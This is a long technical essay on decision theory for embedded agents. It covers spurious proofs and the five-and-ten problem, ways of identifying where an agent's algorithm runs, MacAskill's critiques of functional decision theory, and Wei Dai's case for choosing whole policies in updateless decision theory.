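Under FDT, an agent supposes that its function returns each available action in turn and works out what would follow. This is easy in the twin dilemma, because whoever states the problem also states what depends on the function. An agent that has only a description of the world has to discover what depends on its function. It can reach absurd answers using logic and probability, even when it knows every fact about its situation.

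### A world written as a program

Vladimir Slepnev's model of the problem, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, removes all uncertainty. The world is a deterministic program, world(), that calls the agent's program, agent(), in one or more places and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem could look like this, where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both:

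```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque_box if choice == 1 else opaque_box + 1000
```

The first call is the predictor's simulation and the second is the real choice. Since agent() has no input and does not randomise, both calls return the same value. world() therefore returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if it returns 2. The last line can never produce 1,001,000, because that would require the two calls to return different values.

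In an ordinary control problem, someone changes the result by adjusting a variable, but *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that world() has no variable to adjust, so its output is already fixed. Slepnev's agent instead searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". It then returns the action for which it has proved the highest utility. In the Newcomb program, both statements it needs follow from the code of world() alone, and the agent returns 1.

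One of those statements has a false premise, because agent() does not return 2. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever comes after "then", so "If agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is as true as the same statement with 1,000. Slepnev explains that the agent cannot find a proof of the 5,000,000 version, because it would then return 2 to get the five million, world() would return 1,000, and the agent's axioms would have proved something false.

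This argument shows that the agent won't overrate an action, but an agent that acts on the first suitable proof it finds may still underrate one.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. LessWrong's article *5-and-10* informally describes how the agent could go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger amount, concludes that $5 must be the larger amount, and takes it.

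Demski and Garrabrant give a version in code. The world, U(), returns 5 if the agent, A(), returns 5, and 10 if it returns 10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it returns 5, not 10 as one might expect, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, if P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

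Now let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is also true.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
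6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and returns 5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent mistakenly treats "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as showing what taking the $10 would bring about, when the statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer does not help, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

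### Restricting the search for proofs

An agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever they show about the two bills. In the simple world above, it would then take the $10, because it is very easy to prove what each bill is worth. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The natural proof now has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and so may be much shorter. A limit on proof length is not a reliable safeguard either, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

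Vladimir Nesov proposed a different repair, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. A sound system, one that proves only truths, therefore cannot contain such a proof. This also rules out the spurious proof about the $10. The agent can prove that U() = 10 if A() = 10, so a proof that U() = 0 if A() = 10 would let it prove that A() is not 10.

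*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers simple agents that, for each action, go through the possible utilities in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. It proves that this search is safe in every world only if the agent starts with the highest possible utility for every action. An agent that instead starts with 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill takes the $5, by a Löbian argument like the one above. Starting with the highest utility is safe because a spurious proof would make an action look so good that the agent would take it and refute the proof.

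His agents use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement has a proof of any length. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* gives a version of Nesov's rule that doesn't need unlimited search. In this version, any proof that the agent will not take an action must be longer than the proof of what the action is worth. Benson-Tilsen also worries that the rule works by sabotaging the agent's knowledge of itself, and that an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, since an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

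Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a further limit. Their procedure goes through outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the current one. It finds the best policy for which any outcome is provable when it evaluates its own options, but it can fail when it evaluates another program's. Suppose High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the other program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returned Med, the outcome would be 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Med, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

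### Setting a node in a graph

Causal models avoid the contradiction by removing its source. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, to set a variable in a system of equations, one deletes the variable's own equation and puts the chosen value into all the others. The result is exactly defined once the equations are specified.

FDT applies this method to an algorithm's output, which here would mean deleting the fact that agent() returns 5 and putting 10 wherever the world uses the result. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of the world might consist of molecules, with no node labelled "the agent's algorithm". Someone has to find the algorithm in the model and draw an arrow to everything that depends on its output. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the model needs an arrow to the opponent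 and a source of randomness. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, or may rely on a poor model of it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for drawing these arrows.

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is consistent because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They objected that a predictor of her real function would still predict what that function does. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would also have to imagine every predictor of her function behaving as though the function were different. Schwarz's supposition avoids the contradiction, but the agent still needs to know what else to suppose is different.

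Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general theory of such suppositions, but say that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrower questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output, and that people answer these fairly well. People do seem to manage when someone has described the predictor to them, but that doesn't show how to program a machine to do it.

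### Conditioning on an uncertain output

An agent could treat its output as uncertain and work out what to expect given each possible value. A standard Bayesian agent can't do this, because it is certain of every logical truth, including what its own code returns. If it is choosing between $5 and $10 and knows that it will take the $5, then the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and the probability of anything given that it takes the $10 is 0/0.

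An agent with a little doubt about its hardware can calculate what each action would bring about, but its answer may still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. When this agent considers the best action, it infers that it would probably be damaged and need an expensive reset. But the damage would be a cause of the action rather than a result of it, so it isn't a reason against taking the action.

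Assigning accurate probabilities to logical statements isn't enough either. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent relies on a module that gives 99% probability to two statements: "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2, which makes both statements true, so checking the module's predictions would never expose the problem.

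The agent could also learn from experience by occasionally taking an action at random, provided it cannot predict when it will do so. Demski and Garrabrant object that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a predictable one. In their example, an interviewer can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. A rare random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer might not foresee it or might overlook it, but she would not get the job if she stole habitually.

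The Newcomb program shows how random exploration depends on the meaning of "action". Suppose the agent normally returns 1, but returns 2 with a small probability ε, using a separate random draw for each call. When the real choice is 2, the prediction was still 1 with probability 1 − ε, so taking both boxes pays an average of

1,000,000(1 − ε) + 1,000

which is $1,000 more than taking one box pays. If the two calls share a random draw, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one box pays $1,000,000. An agent that explores with separate draws learns the value of its local act, and one that shares its draws learns the value of its output.

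Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when rewards depend on the policy, agents that learn a value for each action cannot settle on a policy that is not ratifiable, even if it is the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result and tests an agent that evaluates policies more directly, by their lowest expected utility over a set of hypotheses. The agent is a working program for small Newcomb-like problems, but its programmers give it a model of the type of environment it is in.

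Conditional oracles address the division by zero directly. They build on reflective oracles, which answer whether a randomising program outputs 1 with probability above some threshold, even when that program consults the oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that it may answer at random if the probability equals the threshold. A program written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts then outputs 1 half the time, and no paradox arises. A computer can approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right values.

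An ordinary reflective oracle still does not constrain what would follow from an action with probability zero, so an EDT agent can always take the $5 without inconsistency. A conditional oracle answers questions about one event given another, and its answers must be limits of answers from nearby cases in which every possible answer has positive probability. In all of those cases, the agent sometimes takes the $10 and receives $10 when it does. The conditional value of taking the $10 is therefore also $10 in the limit, so the agent takes the $10.

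The method can fail when an agent makes two decisions. Suppose it first chooses between 0 and going on, and if it goes on, it chooses between ½ and 1. The definition permits a solution in which the agent always goes on and takes ½. In the nearby cases it rarely chooses 1, and when it does, its first choice is usually 0. Choosing 1 therefore looks like evidence that the agent chose badly in the first decision.

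Recent work on agents that predict themselves also leaves open which kind of dependence should count. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents form joint beliefs about their own actions and their environment, so they treat their own actions as evidence about what other agents will do and reason as EDT recommends. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to study Self-AIXI, an idealised learning agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. The agent follows evidential decision theory under the paper's definition of an action's value, but another definition would make it follow causal decision theory for a single step at a time. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies related agents but does not cover updateless decision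 theory.

### Dependence that the source code does not show

When every call to agent() is visible in the world's code, the agent hardly needs proofs. As a commenter on Slepnev's post observed, it can replace all the calls with a constant, run the program, and repeat this for each action. But the world might instead call agent1() and agent2(), two programs with different code that always return the same value as the agent. The agent's own program then appears nowhere in the source. To find the dependence, the agent has to prove that the two programs are equivalent to its own. Someone could make this as hard as they liked by rewriting the code in another language or running it inside several layers of emulators. (What makes two programs the same algorithm is a further question.)

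A program can also depend on another's output without running any version of it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma. It searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent cooperates, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the limit is high enough, two DupocBots cooperate with each other, through the same kind of Löbian reasoning that misleads the agent with the two bills. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have formalised games of this type in the proof-checking language Lean 4, with software that writes the proofs of cooperation automatically.

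Gary Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem shows how hidden dependence can hurt an agent. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as fixed regardless of its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's reasoning in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

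In a formal version, the predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound. It checks all ZFC proofs up to a certain length and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent checks PA proofs of any length, looking for the highest payoff first. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove how it ends and therefore what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the most the agent can prove is that taking both pays $1,000, and it still takes both. ZFC has a short proof of all this, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

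The agent does well if the two exchange proof systems, so that the predictor checks PA proofs of any length and the agent checks ZFC proofs up to a limit. The agent cannot run the predictor to the end. But it has a short proof that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box, because PA can trace the agent's finite search and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. The agent therefore proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

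In the first agent's defence, PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable. But it still proves that taking one box would pay nothing, even though the predictor is looking for exactly the kind of agent that takes one box. An agent might avoid this by first searching briefly for a proof that the prediction matches its choice, and acting on that proof before it simulates the predictor.

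Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar disadvantage in Slepnev's game. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The human knows that the agent can predict people, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human wins $9 because the agent treats the human's number as fixed, even though the human chose it by thinking about how the agent would respond.

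### What has a definition

In a world program, utility is the number world() returns and the output is the value of agent(). If the program randomises, expected utility is an ordinary average. Defining what it means for an output to raise expected utility is harder, because this requires comparing two values of world(), and a deterministic program has only one.

Someone outside the program can often supply the other value. If the calls are visible, she can replace them, and if she has a causal model, she can change its equations. For worlds in which any two agents that return the same action receive the same utility, Benson-Tilsen gives a more general definition, in which an action's value is the utility an agent that takes it would receive. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, putting a different agent into the world requires first dividing it into an agent and a world with a hole for one,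 and making that division is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world has to make it for itself.

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, even an outside observer cannot use Benson-Tilsen's definition, because the output alone does not determine the payoff. The one-line program "return 1" is easy to predict, so the predictor puts the million in the box and the program receives it. Another program might also return 1, but only after a calculation that has no short proof of its result, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the program receives nothing. A program that always returns 2 receives $1,000. Compared with that program, returning 1 gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second.

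## When two processes count as running the same algorithm

An agent choosing an output needs to know where else that output will appear. In the twin dilemma, the players reason exactly alike by stipulation. Other pairs may be made of the same materials, run the same code or only produce the same results, and the agent has to decide which of these similarities matters.

### Five criteria, from strict to loose

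The last column of the table lists the players a selfish agent would cooperate with in the twin dilemma if she were choosing for every process that the criterion counts as running the same algorithm as her own.

| Criterion | A pair it joins | A pair it separates | She cooperates with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same physical structure and input | Atom-for-atom duplicates in identical rooms | A pink calculator and a green one of the same model | Perfect duplicates only |
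| Same code and input | One program on a phone and on a mainframe | Two programs that sort lists by different methods | Copies of her program on any hardware |
| Same function from inputs to outputs | A calculator and a person who adds correctly | Two calculators, one of which displays every minus sign reversed | Equivalent programs with the same input |
| Same choice after relabelling | A twin in a red room and a twin in a blue room | A calculator that adds and one that multiplies | Twins whose rooms or buttons have different labels as well |
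| Statistical similarity | Two relatives who usually choose alike | Two people whose choices are uncorrelated | Anyone whose choice is correlated enough with hers |

The physical criterion is too strict for almost anything outside a thought experiment. Under it, if one twin has an extra freckle, the agent should treat the other's choice as fixed and take the $1,000. Even Leslie's mirror-image double meets the criterion only if we match his left hand with the original's right.

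Comparing code removes the dependence on materials. But if a programmer rewrites one twin's program in another language, this test implies that the agent should now defect, even though the new program makes the same choices as the old one. A commenter on *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* thinks a good decision theory should recognise when procedures reach the same results by different methods.

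FDT therefore compares functions. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, and the calculators don't need a shared history either. If people and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree without any common cause. In *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, someone predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator both depend on the addition function, though a brain and a chip add in very different ways.

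This criterion leaves open which inputs matter. If two functions must agree on every possible input, a twin who would behave differently only in a situation that never arises is a separate agent. If they must agree only on the present input, a machine that always presses "cooperate" counts as a copy of any agent who cooperates, even though the machine would still cooperate if the agent defected.

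In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function's input includes the agent's whole model of the world as well as what she observes. Two FDT agents with different childhood memories therefore have different inputs. The formula sets the output for only one of those inputs, so any link between the two agents has to come from the graph.

Relabelling can show that two programs behave alike despite some differences in their inputs. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post imagines an agent in a red room and a twin in a blue one. The agent's program is written in C, and the twin's is written in a language identical to C except that capital and small letters are swapped. If the agent's program cooperates, we can write down every step by which it does so. If swapping "red" and "blue" throughout this record produces another valid record, the program also cooperates in the blue room. Translating the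 program into the twin's language doesn't change its behaviour, so the twin cooperates too. The proof works only if the program treats the two colours alike. If it has a rule about red rooms, swapping the words may produce steps that it would never take.

A criterion of statistical similarity counts far more pairs of processes as running the same algorithm, and it removes the difference between FDT and EDT. Bentham's Bulldog considers a predictor that only tests for a gene correlated with taking both boxes. A theory that relied on correlations would recommend taking one box, whereas FDT is supposed to recommend taking both, as it does when the predictor only checks for a two-boxing professor.

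An FDT agent might try to count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude genes and lesions. But suppose a program checks people for the lesion from the smoking case and, if they have it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The program's result is correlated with the agent's choice, so she would abstain from smoking, although abstaining wouldn't protect her.

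### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which function a physical process computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays every answer with the opposite sign. The ordinary calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 and −3 for 5 − 8, while the foreign one shows −7336 and 3.

If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If people in the other country write negative numbers without a sign and put a dash in front of positive ones, the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. The circuits are the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm depends on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols. FDT would then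 recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two under another.

MacAskill is right that the circuits don't determine what the dash means. A commenter on his essay replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning each display on one corresponds to exactly one display on the other, and that this is enough. If the agent's simulation returns "une boîte" when she returns "one box", she can still work out what follows from each of her options.

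Suppose the simulation ends by turning a lamp on or off, and a machine fills the opaque box if the lamp is on. People could disagree about whether a lit lamp means "one box" or "two boxes", but the box would be full either way. The agent needs to know which of her choices goes with a lit lamp, and that depends on the wiring. Similarly, suppose the other player in the twin dilemma always does the opposite of what the agent does. Someone could describe that player as running the same algorithm with the labels reversed, or a different one. On both descriptions, the agent gets nothing if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects.

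In another reply, a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post proposed that two processes run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps someone work out the other's. The foreign calculator passes this test. The commenter admitted that the test works only for calculations hard enough that a shortcut is useful, since anyone can add two numbers without looking at a second calculator. But an agent who is still deciding doesn't yet know her own output, so she can use the test to look for copies of herself.

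MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs its physical states with the algorithm's states. If any mapping will do, many processes run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to suppose that the economy was different whenever she supposed that her algorithm returned something different, and this could change which option looks best.

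Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied to MacAskill that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and that a successful account should not have this consequence. He thinks other people need such an account too. For example, anyone who believes that an animal's suffering depends on the computations in its brain, whatever the brain is made of, has to say which computations a brain performs. This argument doesn't apply to people who reject that view of the mind.

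One possible restriction is that the mapping must be fixed in advance and must also cover inputs the process never received. The foreign calculator meets this requirement because its rule about the dash works for every sum. A mapping that someone draws up after watching the economy does not, because it doesn't cover what the economy would do if the agent faced a different choice. This restriction would exclude most accidental matches, though it is only a sketch.

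### Whether the theories are about the same agent

Some critics think FDT and CDT disagree more about what an agent is than about how to choose. Under CDT, the agent is a particular physical thing and her twin is somebody else, whereas under FDT the agent is an algorithm that is also running in her twin. The twin dilemma would then be a problem with two agents under CDT and one under FDT. If so, the fact that FDT twins win a million dollars each and CDT twins only a thousand doesn't show that FDT has a better rule for choosing, because the two rules address different problems.

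The critics illustrate this with an invented "genetic decision theory", in which an agent is a set of genes. On this theory, identical twins are one agent because they have the same genes, so whatever one does, the other does. The theory recommends that they cooperate and predicts that each will get $1,000,000. If winnings were a good reason to adopt a view of what agents are, they would be a reason to identify people with their genes.

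An obvious reply is that the genetic theory makes false predictions, since identical twins often make different choices. If one twin follows the genetic theory and the other follows CDT, the first cooperates, expects a million dollars and gets nothing, while the second leaves with $1,001,000. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always make the same choice. The critics accept the reply but say it supports their position, because it rejects the genetic theory for being inaccurate. They would first settle what an agent is on grounds of accuracy, then compare decision theories.

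However, predictive accuracy doesn't decide between FDT and CDT. A CDT agent can be as certain as an FDT agent that her exact duplicate will press the same button as she does. She still defects, because she doesn't regard the duplicate's choice as hers to make. So the comparison with genes doesn't refute FDT, but FDT's defenders, who dismiss the genetic theory because it makes a false prediction, can't dismiss CDT for the same reason.

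### Finding the agent in a physical description

CDT also needs a rule that connects the agent to the physical world. Caspar Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* raises this problem for both CDT and EDT. A complete physical description of the world might list the position of every particle without marking any as "me". An EDT agent who wants to condition on taking one box has to know which physical events would count as her taking it, and a CDT agent has to know which physical variable to set.

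Oesterheld notes that an agent's behaviour is quite sensitive to the rule it uses. He doubts that a correct rule exists, because he suspects that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements "can't be objectively true or false" and sees no way to test them. If he is right, MacAskill's objection also affects CDT, the theory MacAskill prefers. A human who follows CDT can usually ignore the difficulty because she can see her own hands, but a program that has only a physical model of the universe can't ignore it.

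Oesterheld thinks that logical decision theories, the family to which FDT belongs, avoid the problem. The clearest examples are agents that search for proofs, which work out what follows if agent() returns 1 and never have to locate themselves among the particles. But the graph version of FDT still faces Soares and Fallenstein's problem of finding the algorithm in a model made of molecules.

Learning from experience might favour the algorithmic view. Demski imagines a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The two moves always match, so the robot might find it easier to learn that it controls both than to discover that they come from separate computers. He concedes that a dependence learned this way could be an accident of the learning method, with no principled basis.

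John Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* tries to derive the boundary of an agent from a general account of abstraction. An astronomer can treat distant stars as points with a certain mass, position and momentum because, once she knows these, details of the plasma inside one star give her no further information about another. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction is valid when the details it leaves out of one part are independent of the details it leaves out of the others.

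Calling a running program an agent is also an abstraction. It keeps the fact that the output maximises some objective, given the input, and discards the loops and function calls that produce it. If two instances have the same source code, the discarded details are the same in both. Treating each instance as a separate agent therefore leaves out details that are not independent, and the abstraction fails. Drawing one boundary around both instances and their source code avoids this. Randomising can also help, because separate random draws may make the details of the two instances independent enough to treat them as two agents.

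Wentworth identifies two serious gaps in the idea. First, the payoff depends only on what the instances do, so it is unclear why correlations between their internal details should matter to either of them. He tentatively answers that an agent doesn't know its own behaviour in advance, so knowing that another program has the same internal structure is useful evidence about what that program will do. He calls this answer "hand-wavy". Second, if programs evolve separately and end up computing the same function, their internal details could be independent, so his criterion would treat them as two agents even if they always acted alike. Here he defers to Demski's argument that decision theory should be concerned with behaviour that matches for a reason, not by chance.

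The proposal also describes agents without prescribing how they should act. The abstraction applies only if the combined system maximises something. Two copies of a program that always defects are as closely related as two copies of one that always cooperates, but a pair that earns $1,000 each when it could have earned $1,000,000 each is a poor example of a maximiser. The pair might therefore not count as a single agent under Wentworth's criterion, but that would not give either copy a reason to cooperate.

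In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to define mathematically which computations the physical world runs. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the results of computations and the state of the physical world together. Hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms, such as particles or fields. An operation called the bridge transform determines from a hypothesis which facts about computations are physically present. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical state would have to be different if the program returned something else. An agent can use the bridge transform to find where in the world its own program runs.

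This test doesn't work with an ordinary probability distribution. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 allows no possibility of a different answer, so everything in the physical world must fit the true answer. The transform then implies that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel instead use sets of probability distributions, which can leave a program's result open without assigning it a definite probability.

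This idea gives a sensible answer for MacAskill's calculators. Both displays would be different if 6288 + 1048 had a different value, so both machines compute the sum, whatever anyone takes the dash to mean. The transform replaces the vague question of which algorithm a machine runs with a definition, but it starts from a hypothesis about how computations and physical states are related, and the agent still has to learn which hypothesis is correct.

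In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy writes that the strongest objection to the theory comes from its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. Most people would prefer that a mind in constant agony did not exist, so their preferences seem to violate the principle. Kosoy finds every solution she knows of to be philosophically strange, but the theory is still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

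### Degrees of similarity

Every criterion in the table except statistical similarity is all-or-nothing. Suppose a programmer copies the agent's program and adds an instruction to reverse the result on one day in ten, chosen at random. The copy now has different code and computes a different function, so an agent who required either to be the same would defect and take the $1,000. But if she cooperates, the copy cooperates nine times in ten, and if she defects, it cooperates one time in ten. On average, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting is worth $100,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

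In general, let c be the probability that the other player would cooperate if the agent's output were "cooperate", and d the probability that the other would cooperate if it were "defect". Lewis's condition for imperfect twins carries over, and she should cooperate whenever c − d is above 0.001. This difference is 1 for an exact copy, 0 for someone whose choice has nothing to do with hers, and −1 for a player who always does the opposite. The altered copy has a value of 0.8. (Cooper and colleagues' dependence functions give the same kind of information for agents who randomise.)

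A yes-or-no criterion can handle the altered copy if one applies it only to the part that contains the agent's original program. It doesn't help when no part is an exact copy, as with a sibling who weighs the same considerations a little differently. The agent can't solve this by using a credence that the other player is an exact copy, because she may be certain that her sibling is not one and still expect their choices to be correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without eliminating it, just as someone who sees 7336 on one calculator can be fairly sure of the other's display despite a small chance of a fault.

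Degrees also matter for MacAskill's objection that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical process that makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. He then alters it in tiny steps until it becomes a predictor that models their decisions. At some step, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter.

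Demski and another commenter replied that any theory that picks the best option has such switches. If a hotel raises its price a penny at a time, a guest will eventually prefer the hotel next door. That is true, but the two hotels are almost equally good when the guest switches. With a yes-or-no criterion, a tiny change to a twin's program can turn cooperating from $999,000 better than defecting to $1,000 worse. If the agent uses c − d instead, the advantage of cooperating can shrink gradually, and her choice changes only when the two options are worth the same. The reply therefore works only if FDT has a measure of partial similarity.

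Functional decision theory does not yet have a theory of algorithmic similarity, though Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version needs one. They say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the predictor's output should still vary with the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a theory is possible. If the other player is the agent's brother, or if the two players are successive versions of the same language model, he can make sense of how likely one is to cooperate given that the other does, but he sees no other measure of similarity that stands out as the right one.

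Demski sketches how a partial connection might arise, using MacAskill's example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale is part of the reason one Scottish woman takes both boxes. When she considers what would happen if she took one box, she should perhaps assume that the other readers would take one too.

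Say that the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots only if most of them take one box, and that all the readers currently take two. If 45% of Scots take one box, the supposition raises the figure to 55% and the box is full. If 30% do, it rises only to 40% and the box stays empty. To work this out, she has to know why she and other Scots choose as they do, not just how often their choices match.

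## Instances with different information: single outputs or whole policies

Two instances can run the same program but receive different inputs. An agent choosing an output for her own input must then work out what her choice implies about the program's output on the other input, and sometimes no answer helps her. In the game with the green and red buttons, for example, instances that can read their room numbers do best by pressing different colours. Wei Dai noticed that his own decision theory could fail to find such a policy.

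### Two instances that must differ

Dai set out the original form of updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that receives an input looks for every place where the world runs its program on that input, then returns the output with the best overall results. Dai's counterexample is a game for two copies of one agent. One copy learns that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Without communicating, each chooses the letter A or B. Each wins $10 if the letters differ and nothing if they match.

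Suppose copy 1 thinks that if she prints A, copy 2 will print A as well. By symmetry, if she prints B, copy 2 will print B, so both letters seem worthless. If she thinks instead that copy 2 will print the opposite letter, both seem worth $10. Either way she has no reason to prefer one letter, so she breaks the tie with a rule, such as taking the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and uses the same rule, so both print A and win nothing.

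Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. There are four:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings still tie for best, but this tie does no harm. Both copies make the same comparison before they take their numbers into account, so they break the tie in the same way and settle on the same mapping. Each then looks up the letter for her own number. (If they broke the tie with separate coin tosses, they could still fail.)

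McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two versions side by side. The original version takes the input X as given and looks for the output Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world. M is the probability that E would happen if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The revised version looks for the best mapping f:

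EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The input does not appear in the second formula at all. The agent uses it only afterwards, to return f(X).

The first formula can succeed if M happens to suit the problem. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will print B whatever copy 1 prints, it prints A. If copy 2 is equally sure that copy 1 will print A, it prints B. But whoever writes those certainties into M has already picked the mapping, and the formula gives no reason why the agent should start with them.

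A wrong guess about the other copy's input can lead a copy to choose badly even when only one mapping is best. Suppose an experimenter tells one copy to press button 1 and the other to press button 2. Each copy receives $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A copy who supposes that both will press the same button expects exactly one of them to obey, whichever button she presses, so she sees no advantage in obeying. A CDT instance does better here because she holds the other's behaviour fixed and finds that obeying always pays more.

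LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which treating the other output as fixed can lead an agent to ask for less money than she could get. Someone tosses a coin, shows her the result and lets her ask for $10 or $20. The person also simulates what she would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two requests differ. If she expects the simulated request to be $10, she asks for $10 too. If she instead compares whole policies, which assign a request to each coin result, she finds that always asking for $20 is best.

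The FDT formula given earlier sets the function's output on a single input. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, although the difference doesn't matter in the problems their paper discusses.

Comparing policies takes a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no observations make 1,024 possible inputs, and with two actions for each input there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a 309-digit number. Comparing policies also doesn't settle conflicts of interest. If one policy paid $5 to the first copy and $4 to the second, and another did the reverse, two selfish copies could agree that both policies beat the rest and still have no reason to settle on the same one. Dai saw no principled way for such agents to choose.

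### White, black and grey rooms

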